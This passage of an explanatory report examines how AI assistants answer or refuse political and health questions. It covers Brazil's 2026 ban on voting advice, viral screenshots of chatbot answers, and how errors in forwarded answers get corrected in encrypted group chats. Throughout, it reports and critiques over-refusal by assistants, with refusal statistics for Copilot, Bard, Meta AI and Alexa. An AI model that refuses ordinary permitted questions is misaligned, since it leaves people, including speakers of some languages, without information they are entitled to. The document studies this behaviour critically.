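Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their own developers' documents. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation and at keeping to the limits on regulated advice, such as medical advice. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. GPT-4.1 is now old, so its scores are mainly a reason to check how assistants behave as well as what their developers promise.

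Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026, to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them. That exercise covers the people who ask, and it could naturally be extended to those who might later receive the answer.

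Google was stricter about elections, announcing in December 2023 that it would restrict which election questions its assistant answered. The assistant often suggested that people try Google Search instead. Meta blocked some election questions too. But by May 2026, both companies' assistants were listing and comparing candidates in Brazil.

Developers mostly let their assistants answer health questions. OpenAI's updated usage policies barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. After the update, people spread a claim in late 2025 that ChatGPT would no longer give health advice, but Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health research, said that the model's behaviour had not changed. Google's policy on generative AI forbids users to make misleading claims of expertise in health, which restricts how people use answers more than which questions Gemini declines. Reuters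 reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to give false medical information, because no policy required the information to be accurate.

### Refusals by language and candidate

How often an assistant refuses political questions can depend heavily on the language. For *Chatbots: (S)elected Moderation*, the non-profit AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Copilot election questions before the 2024 European elections. Copilot declined 90% of them in English, 72% in French and 28% in German. Gemini declined 98% of a comparable set. These figures are out of date, but they show a weakness of refusals in multilingual groups, where a member who gets no answer in English can ask again in German and post a translation.

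Refusals can also depend on the politician. In *The Silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh asked chatbots about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians in three languages. Google's assistant, then called Bard, consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search offered the information. Bard was therefore least useful to the people with the poorest access to independent news about Putin. The study does not establish why Google's safeguards worked this way.

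Newer models refuse less. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 declined under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that used pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as arguments for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 3% of requests and Claude Opus 4.1 declined 5%. Llama 4 declined 9%, several times the figure Meta had reported. The two companies used different questions, and a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was asked. Paired requests can show whether a model refuses one side more than the other, which an overall rate may not reveal.

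### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, adopted the strictest rule for the 2026 election. Its *Resolução nº 23.755*, which the judges passed unanimously on 2 March 2026, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties. Their systems also may not express opinions or favour anyone, directly or indirectly, even at a user's request. Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the text, said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering when people decide how to vote.

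The same resolution exempts messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups, from its rules on election propaganda. Assistants are not allowed to tell users whom to vote for, but if one does, the propaganda rules don't stop the user from forwarding the advice to his family. The ban therefore only works if it stops the assistant from giving the advice in the first place.

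It did not work well at first. In April, The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that chatbots were still answering questions about the best candidate. According to Citizen Digital's copy of the story, *Chatbots at the ballot box*, ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, although Freitas had ruled out running. The chatbots ranked President Lula between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, last or not at all.

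ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) compares answers more systematically. In May, the institute asked seven assistants 12 questions, using new free accounts and a fresh chat for each question, and compared the answers with those from a similar test in March, before the rule applied. The table shows the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Assistant | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
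| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI had blocked election questions in March. ITS Rio points out that Meta replaced the underlying model in early April, which may explain the reversal. If so, the update undid a refusal policy just as the law began to require a similar one. The changes for other assistants are less certain, because the May percentages appear to be based on only 11 answers each. Claude's rise, for example, appears to be from two of 12 answers to six of 11, which could be chance.

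The institute also defined ranking broadly, counting every kind whatever the criterion, because no court had settled what the term covers. In one of its examples, Claude declined to name the best candidate but then summarised the polls, with Lula first. A voter could reasonably want that summary, but if someone crops out the refusal and keeps the question "Who is the best candidate?", Lula's lead in the polls looks like Claude's answer.

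Perplexity made a similar substitution in its full answer. Asked about the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, it named Freitas as the strongest and cited a betting market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. Grok came closer to advice, with a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best record on reducing violence. In one answer, DeepSeek declined to recommend anyone and suggested the electoral courts' websites instead.

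References to official sources, such as the courts and party websites, rose from 12% of answers to 30% but did not replace the rankings. ITS Rio gives the second figure as 27% in another passage. Gemini referred people to official sources in 58% of its answers, often at the end, where a screenshot is likely to miss the reference. Factual errors stayed at 4%. Two of the three answers with errors that ITS Rio lists include an outdated party membership, which an assistant can get wrong even if it refuses to recommend anyone.

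Enforcement continued through the campaign. In August, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported that the campaign group Eko had found chatbots making errors about the election and suggesting candidates. The next month, 11 platforms filed compliance plans with the court, including ways to avoid voting recommendations, according to *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026). Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reports that electoral prosecutors opened an inquiry into suspected breaches by companies with generative AI.

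A survey by the Getulio Vargas Foundation found that by October the assistants were avoiding explicit recommendations. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports that they still named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of answers that mentioned both. Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference. Listing the sitting president or the poll leader first could produce the same pattern, but a reader who sees only the top of the list doesn't know that. Assistants could state how they order candidates, or randomize the order so that forwarded answers don't all put the same person first.

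Few places regulate voting advice directly. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that they ranked either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. It warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and urged the developers to prevent such use. The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but a general-purpose assistant that answers a voter's question is not obviously intended to do that.

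### Screenshots that became political events

In February 2024, an Indian user of X posted screenshots of Gemini's answers about whether three leaders were fascists. Gemini wrote that critics had accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist, but its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were far more cautious. The Guardian reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, accused Google of breaking Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

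A week later the Indian government advised companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable AI models to the public, but it dropped that demand in mid-March. Meanwhile, Google announced that it was restricting election questions in India. It had planned to limit such answers since December, so the screenshots cannot be the only reason. Much of the damage came from the comparison between the leaders, which either a uniform refusal or three equally careful answers would have avoided.

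Five months later, refusing to answer caused trouble for Meta AI. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, users posted screenshots in which the assistant would not discuss the attack or denied that it had happened. Joel Kaplan, then a Meta vice-president, said on 30 July that Meta had programmed the assistant not to answer questions about the shooting because chatbots can be unreliable on breaking news. In a small number of cases, it had still given false answers. Trump accused Meta and Google of trying to rig the election.

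Meta's reason for caution was sound, but a reader who sees "I can't provide information about that" cannot tell whether the event is unconfirmed, sensitive or untrue. The assistant could have confirmed that someone had shot at Trump, given the date, and referred people to news reports for the rest. That answer would not have looked like a denial, even when cropped.

A wrong answer can also spread widely before anyone corrects it. After Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline to change the ballot had passed in nine states. The top election officials of five states wrote to Elon Musk that people had shared the claim on several platforms and that Grok had repeated it for more than a week. X then had Grok send people with election questions to Vote.gov, a US government website. Voters lose little by being redirected when they ask about a legal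 deadline, because the official source has a definite answer.

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa caused a dispute in September 2024 when a widely shared video showed it declining to give reasons to vote for Trump but offering some for Kamala Harris. Amazon called this an error and fixed it. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on X after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan and others.

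All these failures became known through public posts, so they are a poor sample of ordinary answers. But they show that refusing is not a safe default. People read a refusal as a political statement when they know what the assistant said about someone else, or when the question concerns an event that everybody has just seen on the news.

### Does forwarding call for more refusals?

An answer that is right with probability q is worth

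V = q × b − (1 − q) × h

to a reader who acts on it, where b is the benefit of a right answer and h is the harm of a wrong one. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. If q = 0.9, b = 1 and h = 5, the answer is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For a thousand such readers, it is worth 400. Forwarding an answer to more people with the same b and h makes the total larger but cannot turn a benefit into a harm.

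For a later reader with an illness that the answer does not account for, h might be 12, which makes the answer worth 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 to that reader. The number of readers then matters. If the person who asked gains 0.4 and each later reader loses 0.3, the total is 0.1 with one later reader but −0.2 with two.

People's choices about what to forward can have the same effect. In the earlier example, selective forwarding lowered accuracy among forwarded answers from 90% to 75%. With q = 0.75 and the original h of 5, a forwarded answer is worth −0.5, even if its readers are no more vulnerable than the asker.

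The comparison so far favours refusing, but it is between an answer and no information, and a group may already have a rumour. The next table gives values for later readers with h = 12.

| What the reader acts on | Chance that it is right | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist's advice | 99% | 0.87 |
| An answer that names the main exceptions | 97% | 0.61 |
| Nothing | – | 0 |
| An answer without exceptions | 90% | −0.3 |
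| A rumour | 50% | −5.5 |

A reader who would otherwise act on the rumour is 5.2 better off with the imperfect answer. If readers who wouldn't act on the rumour would do nothing, answering is better than refusing as long as more than about 5.5% of readers would act on it (0.3 ÷ 5.5).

Referring readers to a pharmacist is very useful if they go. But if everyone who ignores the referral acts on the rumour, about 82% of readers would have to consult the pharmacist for the referral to do better than an answer without exceptions. That is a lot to expect where the nearest pharmacy is an hour away. An answer with exceptions does better than either a refusal or an answer without them, and the previous section explains how to word one.

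An assistant cannot see which rumours are circulating in an encrypted group, but a question may hint at one. Someone who asks "Is it true that onions cure snake bites?" has probably come across the claim. Refusing to answer leaves the rumour uncorrected, while "No, get emergency treatment" is safe to forward to anyone. If a user instead asks for an exact dose for one sick relative, the answer is of little use to other people and may harm them. The assistant then has more reason to withhold the dose, provided that it still gives the warnings that apply to everyone.

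### The cases for and against stricter refusal

Supporters of stricter refusal can point out that a forwarded mistake reaches everyone at once. If 1,000 people each get separate advice with an independent 10% chance of error, about 100 of them will be misled. If they all receive one forwarded answer with the same chance of error, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are misled and a 90% chance that nobody is. The average is the same, but the shared error is more dangerous when it concerns polling hours in one town, where the lost votes could decide a close race. Later readers also can't ask the assistant a follow-up question or describe a symptom that would have changed its advice. A death from a wrong dose is irreversible, so a high value of h is realistic for some questions.

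One argument against refusing health questions is that people without a doctor may lose the best advice available to them, while people with one lose little. Refusals can also leave speakers of one language with less information than others, as Copilot's and Bard's did. People who dislike a refusal can reword the question, switch to another assistant or ask the group, so the answer that eventually circulates may come from the least careful source.

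Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured, above all what people do after a refusal. OpenAI reported that in the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT gave about a million responses that directed people to CanIVote.org, a website run by state election officials. The figure doesn't show how many people went to the site or what the others relied on. A developer could find out by asking a random sample of consenting users, a few days later, what they did next and whether they had told anyone else.

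Expected value is less helpful for a question like "Who should I vote for?", because no expert can establish the right answer, so there is no q to estimate. If assistants answered, one company's model would be advising millions of voters at once, possibly with a slant that neither they nor the company had noticed. Another reason to decline is that Gemini's advice changed for 15% of simulated German voters when researchers repeated the test. An assistant can refuse to recommend a candidate without withholding facts, as long as it still explains what each one proposes and how to vote. Brazil's rule is easiest to defend when courts read it as allowing those explanations. If they treated every list of candidates as a ranking, assistants would have to withhold information that voters can find in a newspaper.

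## How errors are corrected inside closed groups

A developer can correct a wrong answer in the chat where its assistant gave it, but cannot correct the copies that people have passed on. Inside a group chat, correction depends on members, administrators, fact-checking bots and tiplines (accounts where people send suspicious messages to be checked). Nearly all the research is about forwarded rumours, and none of it tracked the correction of an assistant's answer.

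### Why nobody can recall a forwarded answer

Suppose a developer discovers that its assistant has been giving the wrong dose of a common medicine. The developer can fix future answers, search its logs for people who received the wrong dose, and post a correction in their chats. But it cannot tell which groups the wrong answer has been forwarded to, since at best it knows that someone pressed the copy button.

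*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* describes a 2026 experiment in which a chatbot called Drew made false claims about spinach and insomnia. Participants then received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or on a web page. A friend who received Drew's claim as a forwarded message would not see either chatbot's correction, and would look for the web page only if they already doubted the claim.

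A correction could travel the same way as the error, but every person in the chain would have to pass it on. In the ibuprofen example, five people passed on the advice before it reached the work group. If each had an independent 50% chance of passing on a correction, it would reach that group about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The developer would not know that a correction was needed. The assistant's answer was right and a neighbour removed the warning later, so the developer's logs contain no error.

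WhatsApp lets senders delete a message for everyone in a chat for a limited time, and administrators can delete other members' messages. Deletion does not remove copies in other chats, and people who have already read the message may still believe it.

### Corrections by other members

Group members can see the error and often know who posted it, and many say they would speak up. *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp* (Vijaykumar, Rogerson and colleagues, 2021) reports how 726 Brazilian WhatsApp users said they would respond to a false forward about the disease. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 3.90 for correcting the sender, 3.73 for correcting the message in front of the group, and 2.22 for waiting or doing nothing.

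Records of real chats show much less correction. *Community‐Driven Fact‐Checking on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2025) examined two large collections of messages from public and private groups. Corrections were infrequent and were usually polite requests. Senders often ignored them, and some took offence. Administrators made at most about 20% of the corrections. In the private groups from India, Indonesia and Colombia described earlier, Garimella and colleagues found no fact-checks, although professional fact-checkers had already debunked much of the misinformation there.

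Part of the gap may come from where people make corrections. The Brazilians slightly preferred to correct the sender, and a private message to the sender does not appear in a record of the group. But a private correction leaves everyone else in the group with the false claim, unless the sender passes it on. Interviews with 102 people in the UK suggest that the gap also exists because people avoid conflict by not challenging friends and relatives.

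Members may also overestimate how much proof a correction needs. BOOM's *How to be a fact checking warrior on WhatsApp* reports an experiment with WhatsApp users in India in which an unsourced correction from another group member worked about as well as a fact-check from a credible source. This suggests that someone who knows a claim is false can help correct it without a link, but also that a confident member could talk a group out of a true claim.

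### Administrators and group rules

Administrators can delete messages, remove members and restrict who may post, but they do not always want to use these powers. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 WhatsApp administrators in India. Each first used Meta AI to write rules for a group they ran, then looked at mock-ups of a future version that could read the group's messages, flag problems and warn members.

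Most administrators gave Meta AI a brief request and received 12 to 15 general rules. Some suggestions were useful. For a support group for people with albinism, a condition that can impair vision, it suggested that members keep voice messages short and clear. But it had no information about rules a group had adopted after a particular incident unless the administrator mentioned them. In groups of friends and relatives, written rules could seem out of place, and one man expected his friends to mock him for posting any.

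Some administrators wanted a version of the rules that they could paste into the group without any sign that an AI had written it. They wanted to tidy the text, since Meta AI had added phrases such as "Here are your rules". Direct evidence of what happens to an assistant's text before it reaches a WhatsApp group is rare, and this example shows that people may remove the attribution without meaning to hide anything.

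The administrators were wary of letting an AI read their groups. Many felt they had no right to allow this without members' consent, and almost all strongly opposed sharing messages about health or political views. They were more willing to share links to news articles and videos, which they wanted the AI to fact-check. A pasted answer about a relative's illness would therefore be among the messages they were least willing to have checked.

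They also disagreed about who should deliver a warning. In close-knit groups, most preferred to write to the person directly, though a few liked the idea of an AI playing the "bad cop" with an elderly relative. A woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students wanted an AI to message rule-breakers she did not know, because they might harass her if she messaged them herself.

All 20 participants were between 20 and 40 years old and had at least some college education. They were reacting to imagined features, so they might feel differently about a working tool. But an administrator can already ask members to include the question and the assistant's name when they post an AI answer. This rule is easier to apply than a ban on misinformation because nobody has to judge whether the answer is true, though it depends on members being honest about where the text came from.

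### How a tipline recognises a message

A tipline can read a message from an encrypted chat when someone in the chat chooses to send it a copy. Software compares the message with earlier ones. If fact-checkers have already dealt with the claim, the tipline can reply at once. Otherwise, the message joins a queue for people to examine. Wang and colleagues studied rumours archived by LINE bots that also compare new messages with checked ones.

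Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, used separate methods to match pictures and text. For pictures, they used PDQ, a program that turns each image into a fingerprint of ones and zeros, and treated two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differed in fewer than 31 positions. The paper gives the fingerprint length as 64 bits, but PDQ fingerprints have 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, so a limit of 31 is strict.

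Saving a picture in another format changes few positions, so the copies still match. Cropping can change many more. Two screenshots of the same chatbot answer may therefore fail to match if one person cut off the first paragraph or used a different font size.

For text, a language model turns each message into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. The program then calculates how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

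similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the directions are identical, and Kazemi and colleagues required at least 0.9. At this threshold, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 across the languages tested and averaged 0.85 for English and Hindi.

Matching by meaning suits chatbot answers, because an assistant may word the same claim differently for each person. But like watermarking, it can easily miss small cuts to the text. If a tipline matches a cropped answer to the complete version, it could return a verdict of "true" for text that has lost its warning.

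### What the 2019 Indian tipline caught

Kazemi and colleagues tested these methods on a tipline that ran during the 2019 Indian general election and received 157,995 messages in four months. They compared those messages with messages from the same period in the public political groups that Garimella and Eckles had joined.

The tipline had received 67% of the images that people shared more than 100 times in those groups, but only 23% of the equally popular texts. It still did better than published fact-checks, which matched 10% of popular clusters of similar texts (12 of 119). The largest election-related cluster on the tipline was advice on what to demand if a voter's name was missing from the electoral roll. People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages.

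Of the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups. But for items found in both places, only 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after the first tip. These results are hard to reconcile unless a few very popular images spread widely before anyone reported them. If the second result is right, even a fact-check sent to every group at the moment of the first tip would have come too late for about 61% of image shares and 68% of text shares.

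On average, half of the submissions of a checkable claim arrived within five hours, so a fact-check that took a day would have come too late for most of the people who asked about it. LINE Fact Checker, a tipline in Taiwan, saves time by answering repeated questions automatically and sending only new claims to its partner organisations. More than 810,000 people had submitted something to it by October 2024, according to LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?*. It can also read text in pictures and transcribe voice recordings, but its developers acknowledged that a new check still took significant time.

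Tiplines are better suited to popular rumours than to an answer that an AI assistant gave one family. Of the 20,856 clusters of text on the Indian tipline, only 559 contained five or more different messages. An answer about a father's tablets, pasted into a family chat, would probably be in one of the smaller clusters, and fact-checkers with a long queue have little reason to examine a claim that only six people have seen.

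### Do corrections sent through WhatsApp work?

Bowles, Larreguy and Liu tested corrections in people's ordinary WhatsApp chats in Zimbabwe (*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, 2020). They worked with Kubatana, a civil society organisation that sends a newsletter to about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. In the first week, Kubatana sent an extra message explaining how COVID-19 spreads and why people should keep their distance. In the second, the extra message debunked false cures. A random half of the mailing lists received the message on Monday and the rest on Saturday. A survey went out on Thursday, when only the first half had received it.

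The share of correct answers was about 7 percentage points higher among people who had received the message. To measure behaviour, the researchers used a method that lets people admit to something without saying so directly. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities, and others saw the same list plus a visit to friends or family during the lockdown. Everyone reported only how many they had done. The difference between the average counts gives the share of people who had made a visit. That share was 37% among people who had not yet received the message and 7% among those who had.

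A fall of 30 points is large for one short message, but the estimate is imprecise. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 57 points, by a rough calculation from the published p-values. Only 1% to 2% of subscribers answered the survey, and all of them had chosen to hear from Kubatana. The effect was also measured over only three days. The number of responses halved in the second week, perhaps because Kubatana was sending three times as many messages as usual.

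A correction can also become less effective when people see the false claim again. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) asked 468 WhatsApp users in the UK to rate ten false statements about COVID-19, such as the claim that garlic cures it. Participants rated the statements again after seeing ten World Health Organization graphics that debunked them, and a third time after reading ten imitation WhatsApp forwards, five that repeated the misinformation and five that corrected it.

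The graphics made the false statements seem less true. This benefit shrank for the five statements that later forwards supported, but held for the five that later forwards corrected again. The second correction did not reduce belief further. The experiment took place in one session, so it did not measure how long either effect lasts. It suggests that a single correction in a family chat may not be enough if another group keeps sending the same claim.

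In research on debunking messages for WhatsApp users, voice recordings changed beliefs more than text or images did, and people were more willing to pass on a correction from someone close to them. A relative may therefore do more good by recording a ten-second correction than by posting a link.

### Whose verdict people follow

In *Fact Checking Chatbot*, Lim and Perrault (2024) asked whether the source of a verdict matters. They showed 527 Singapore residents pictures of an imitation WhatsApp chat in which a bot labelled 16 news headlines "true" or "false". The bot attributed its verdict to a government website, *The Straits Times* or an AI system, or gave no source. Half of the labels were wrong. Afterwards, participants said how much they trusted each kind of fact-checker.

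| Fact-checker named | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Judgements that agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 58% |
| News outlet | 5.01 | 61% |
| AI system | 4.51 | 68% |
| None | – | 61% |

The study used equal numbers of true and false labels, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with 50% of them. Measured against that baseline, the AI had the most influence, although people said they trusted it least. Lim and Perrault suggest that participants saw it as more neutral. Many of the headlines concerned government policies, and people may doubt a government that checks claims about itself. The result might have been different for headlines unrelated to the government, such as those about back pain.

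This influence made participants' judgements more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 4, their accuracy averaged 3.02 after a correct AI label and 2.33 after an incorrect one, compared with 2.92 and 2.44 across all conditions. If people responded the same way to a better fact-checker, naming the AI would improve their judgements once it was right more than about 52% of the time. A good AI checker would easily exceed that, but its remaining mistakes would also be more persuasive than other checkers' mistakes.

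The bot gave one-word verdicts without reasons, so its answers were more like a tipline's replies than a conversation with an assistant. The experiment also tested how people judge headlines in a picture, with no relative waiting for a response.

### Auntie Meiyu, a bot that interrupts

In Taiwan, a bot called Auntie Meiyu corrects messages within the group chat itself. Carol Hsu, a programmer, built it in late 2018 after seeing more false health messages in her family's LINE group than she could check. Once added to a group, the bot stays silent until it recognises a doubtful message, then posts what fact-checkers have found. According to its website, Auntie Meiyu has more than 300,000 users.

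The bot's appeal is partly social. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s Fact-Checking Ecosystem Makes Impression on International Experts* (2023) quotes no users, but it reports that Gogolook, the company that has helped run the bot since 2020, believes that debunking a relative's message can be embarrassing and that Auntie Meiyu solves this problem. A grandson no longer has to tell his grandmother that she is wrong, but she may still feel embarrassed when the bot corrects her in front of the whole family, and she may know who added it.

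Auntie Meiyu has itself been the subject of a rumour. A chain message claimed that the politician Audrey Tang had developed it to monitor people's groups. The Taiwan FactCheck Center rated the message partly false. Hsu, not Tang, had made the bot, which could not obtain users' personal data and did not store messages. But the bot does receive messages to compare them with a database, so the worry had some basis. In 2021 another chain message warned of "fake friends" that spied on groups, and named several fact-checking bots. The Taiwan FactCheck Center pointed out that some of them, including MyGoPen, could not join groups.

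At the time of the first rumour, the bot used Cofacts, a database to which any registered volunteer can contribute, so its replies were only as reliable as those contributions. A bot that matches text could also interrupt someone who quotes a rumour to debunk it. It cannot correct an error that no fact-checker has seen, which would include most new mistakes by an assistant.

### Speaking when asked or interrupting

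The table compares a checker that answers only when someone asks it with one that reads a group and interrupts.

| | Answers when asked | Interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It receives the messages that someone sends it | It receives other members' messages too |
| Errors it misses | Those that nobody doubts | Those that it does not recognise |
| Effect of a false alarm | It misleads the person who asked | It wrongly accuses the sender in front of everyone |
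| Social cost | Someone still has to tell the group | Nobody has to speak up, but the sender may lose face |

A larger share of the same checker's flags will also be wrong if it interrupts the chat than if people ask it to check messages. Suppose it catches 80% of false messages and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. In a group with 200 messages a day, two of them false, it would flag an average of 1.6 false messages and about two true ones each day, so more than half of its interruptions would be mistakes. If people instead sent it 100 messages that they already doubted, 30 of them false, it would flag an average of 24 false messages and fewer than one true one.

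These numbers are invented, but the difference arises whenever false messages make up a larger share of what people submit than of what the group contains. The drawback of waiting for questions is that a checker never sees the plausible errors that everyone believes. An assistant's fluent answer with one wrong dose could easily be such an error.

A bot can also post errors uninvited. In 2024, Meta AI answered questions in some Facebook groups, which are not end-to-end encrypted, if nobody had replied within an hour. In a group for giving away unwanted items, it offered a used camera and an air conditioner, neither of which existed, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* (2024). Administrators could turn the feature off.

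*Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent that follows a spoken conversation and checks it against a document. In one mode it "raises its hand" and waits for a participant to let it speak, so the group decides whether a correction is worth the embarrassment. According to the paper, this embarrassment grows with differences in status, a familiar problem in families. Only 23 people rated the system, and a researcher led every live session, which may have made the errors unusually easy to catch. A bot in a group chat could do something similar by messaging the sender privately and letting them correct the message themselves, though it would still have to read the group's messages.

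### Asking an assistant to check a forward

A general-purpose assistant can assess a claim that is not in any database, and the WaLLM study showed that people already use assistants this way. But no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how accurately the leading assistants check messages forwarded in private groups, in any language. Full Fact's tests, described earlier, are the nearest substitute.

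The Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that Taiwanese groups had launched an AI fact-checking tool called "True or False Meow", partly because few such tools existed in Chinese. It is a Chrome extension that evaluates web pages, so it is hard to use in a LINE chat on a phone.

An assistant can also check a claim without making its user a better judge of the next one. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a chatbot that led people in three countries through five steps, including comparing a picture with its caption and examining the source. One American looked at a photograph that supposedly showed Amish support for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The participant gave vague replies that did not address the questions. The chatbot carried on, did nearly all the checking itself, and reached the useful conclusion that the picture came from Ohio in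 2020, which it explained to the participant.

When a forwarded message is an assistant's answer, a member who checks it with the same assistant may get the same mistake again, because a new chat does not fill a gap in the model's knowledge. Another company's assistant is more likely to disagree, though it may make the same mistake if both assistants were trained on the same web pages.

A later reader can also supply facts the first person never mentioned. Someone with kidney disease who receives "ibuprofen is fine for back pain" could paste it into an assistant, describe their condition and ask whether the advice applies to them. A good answer would restore the warning the neighbour cut. But the reader would first have to suspect that the message left something out.
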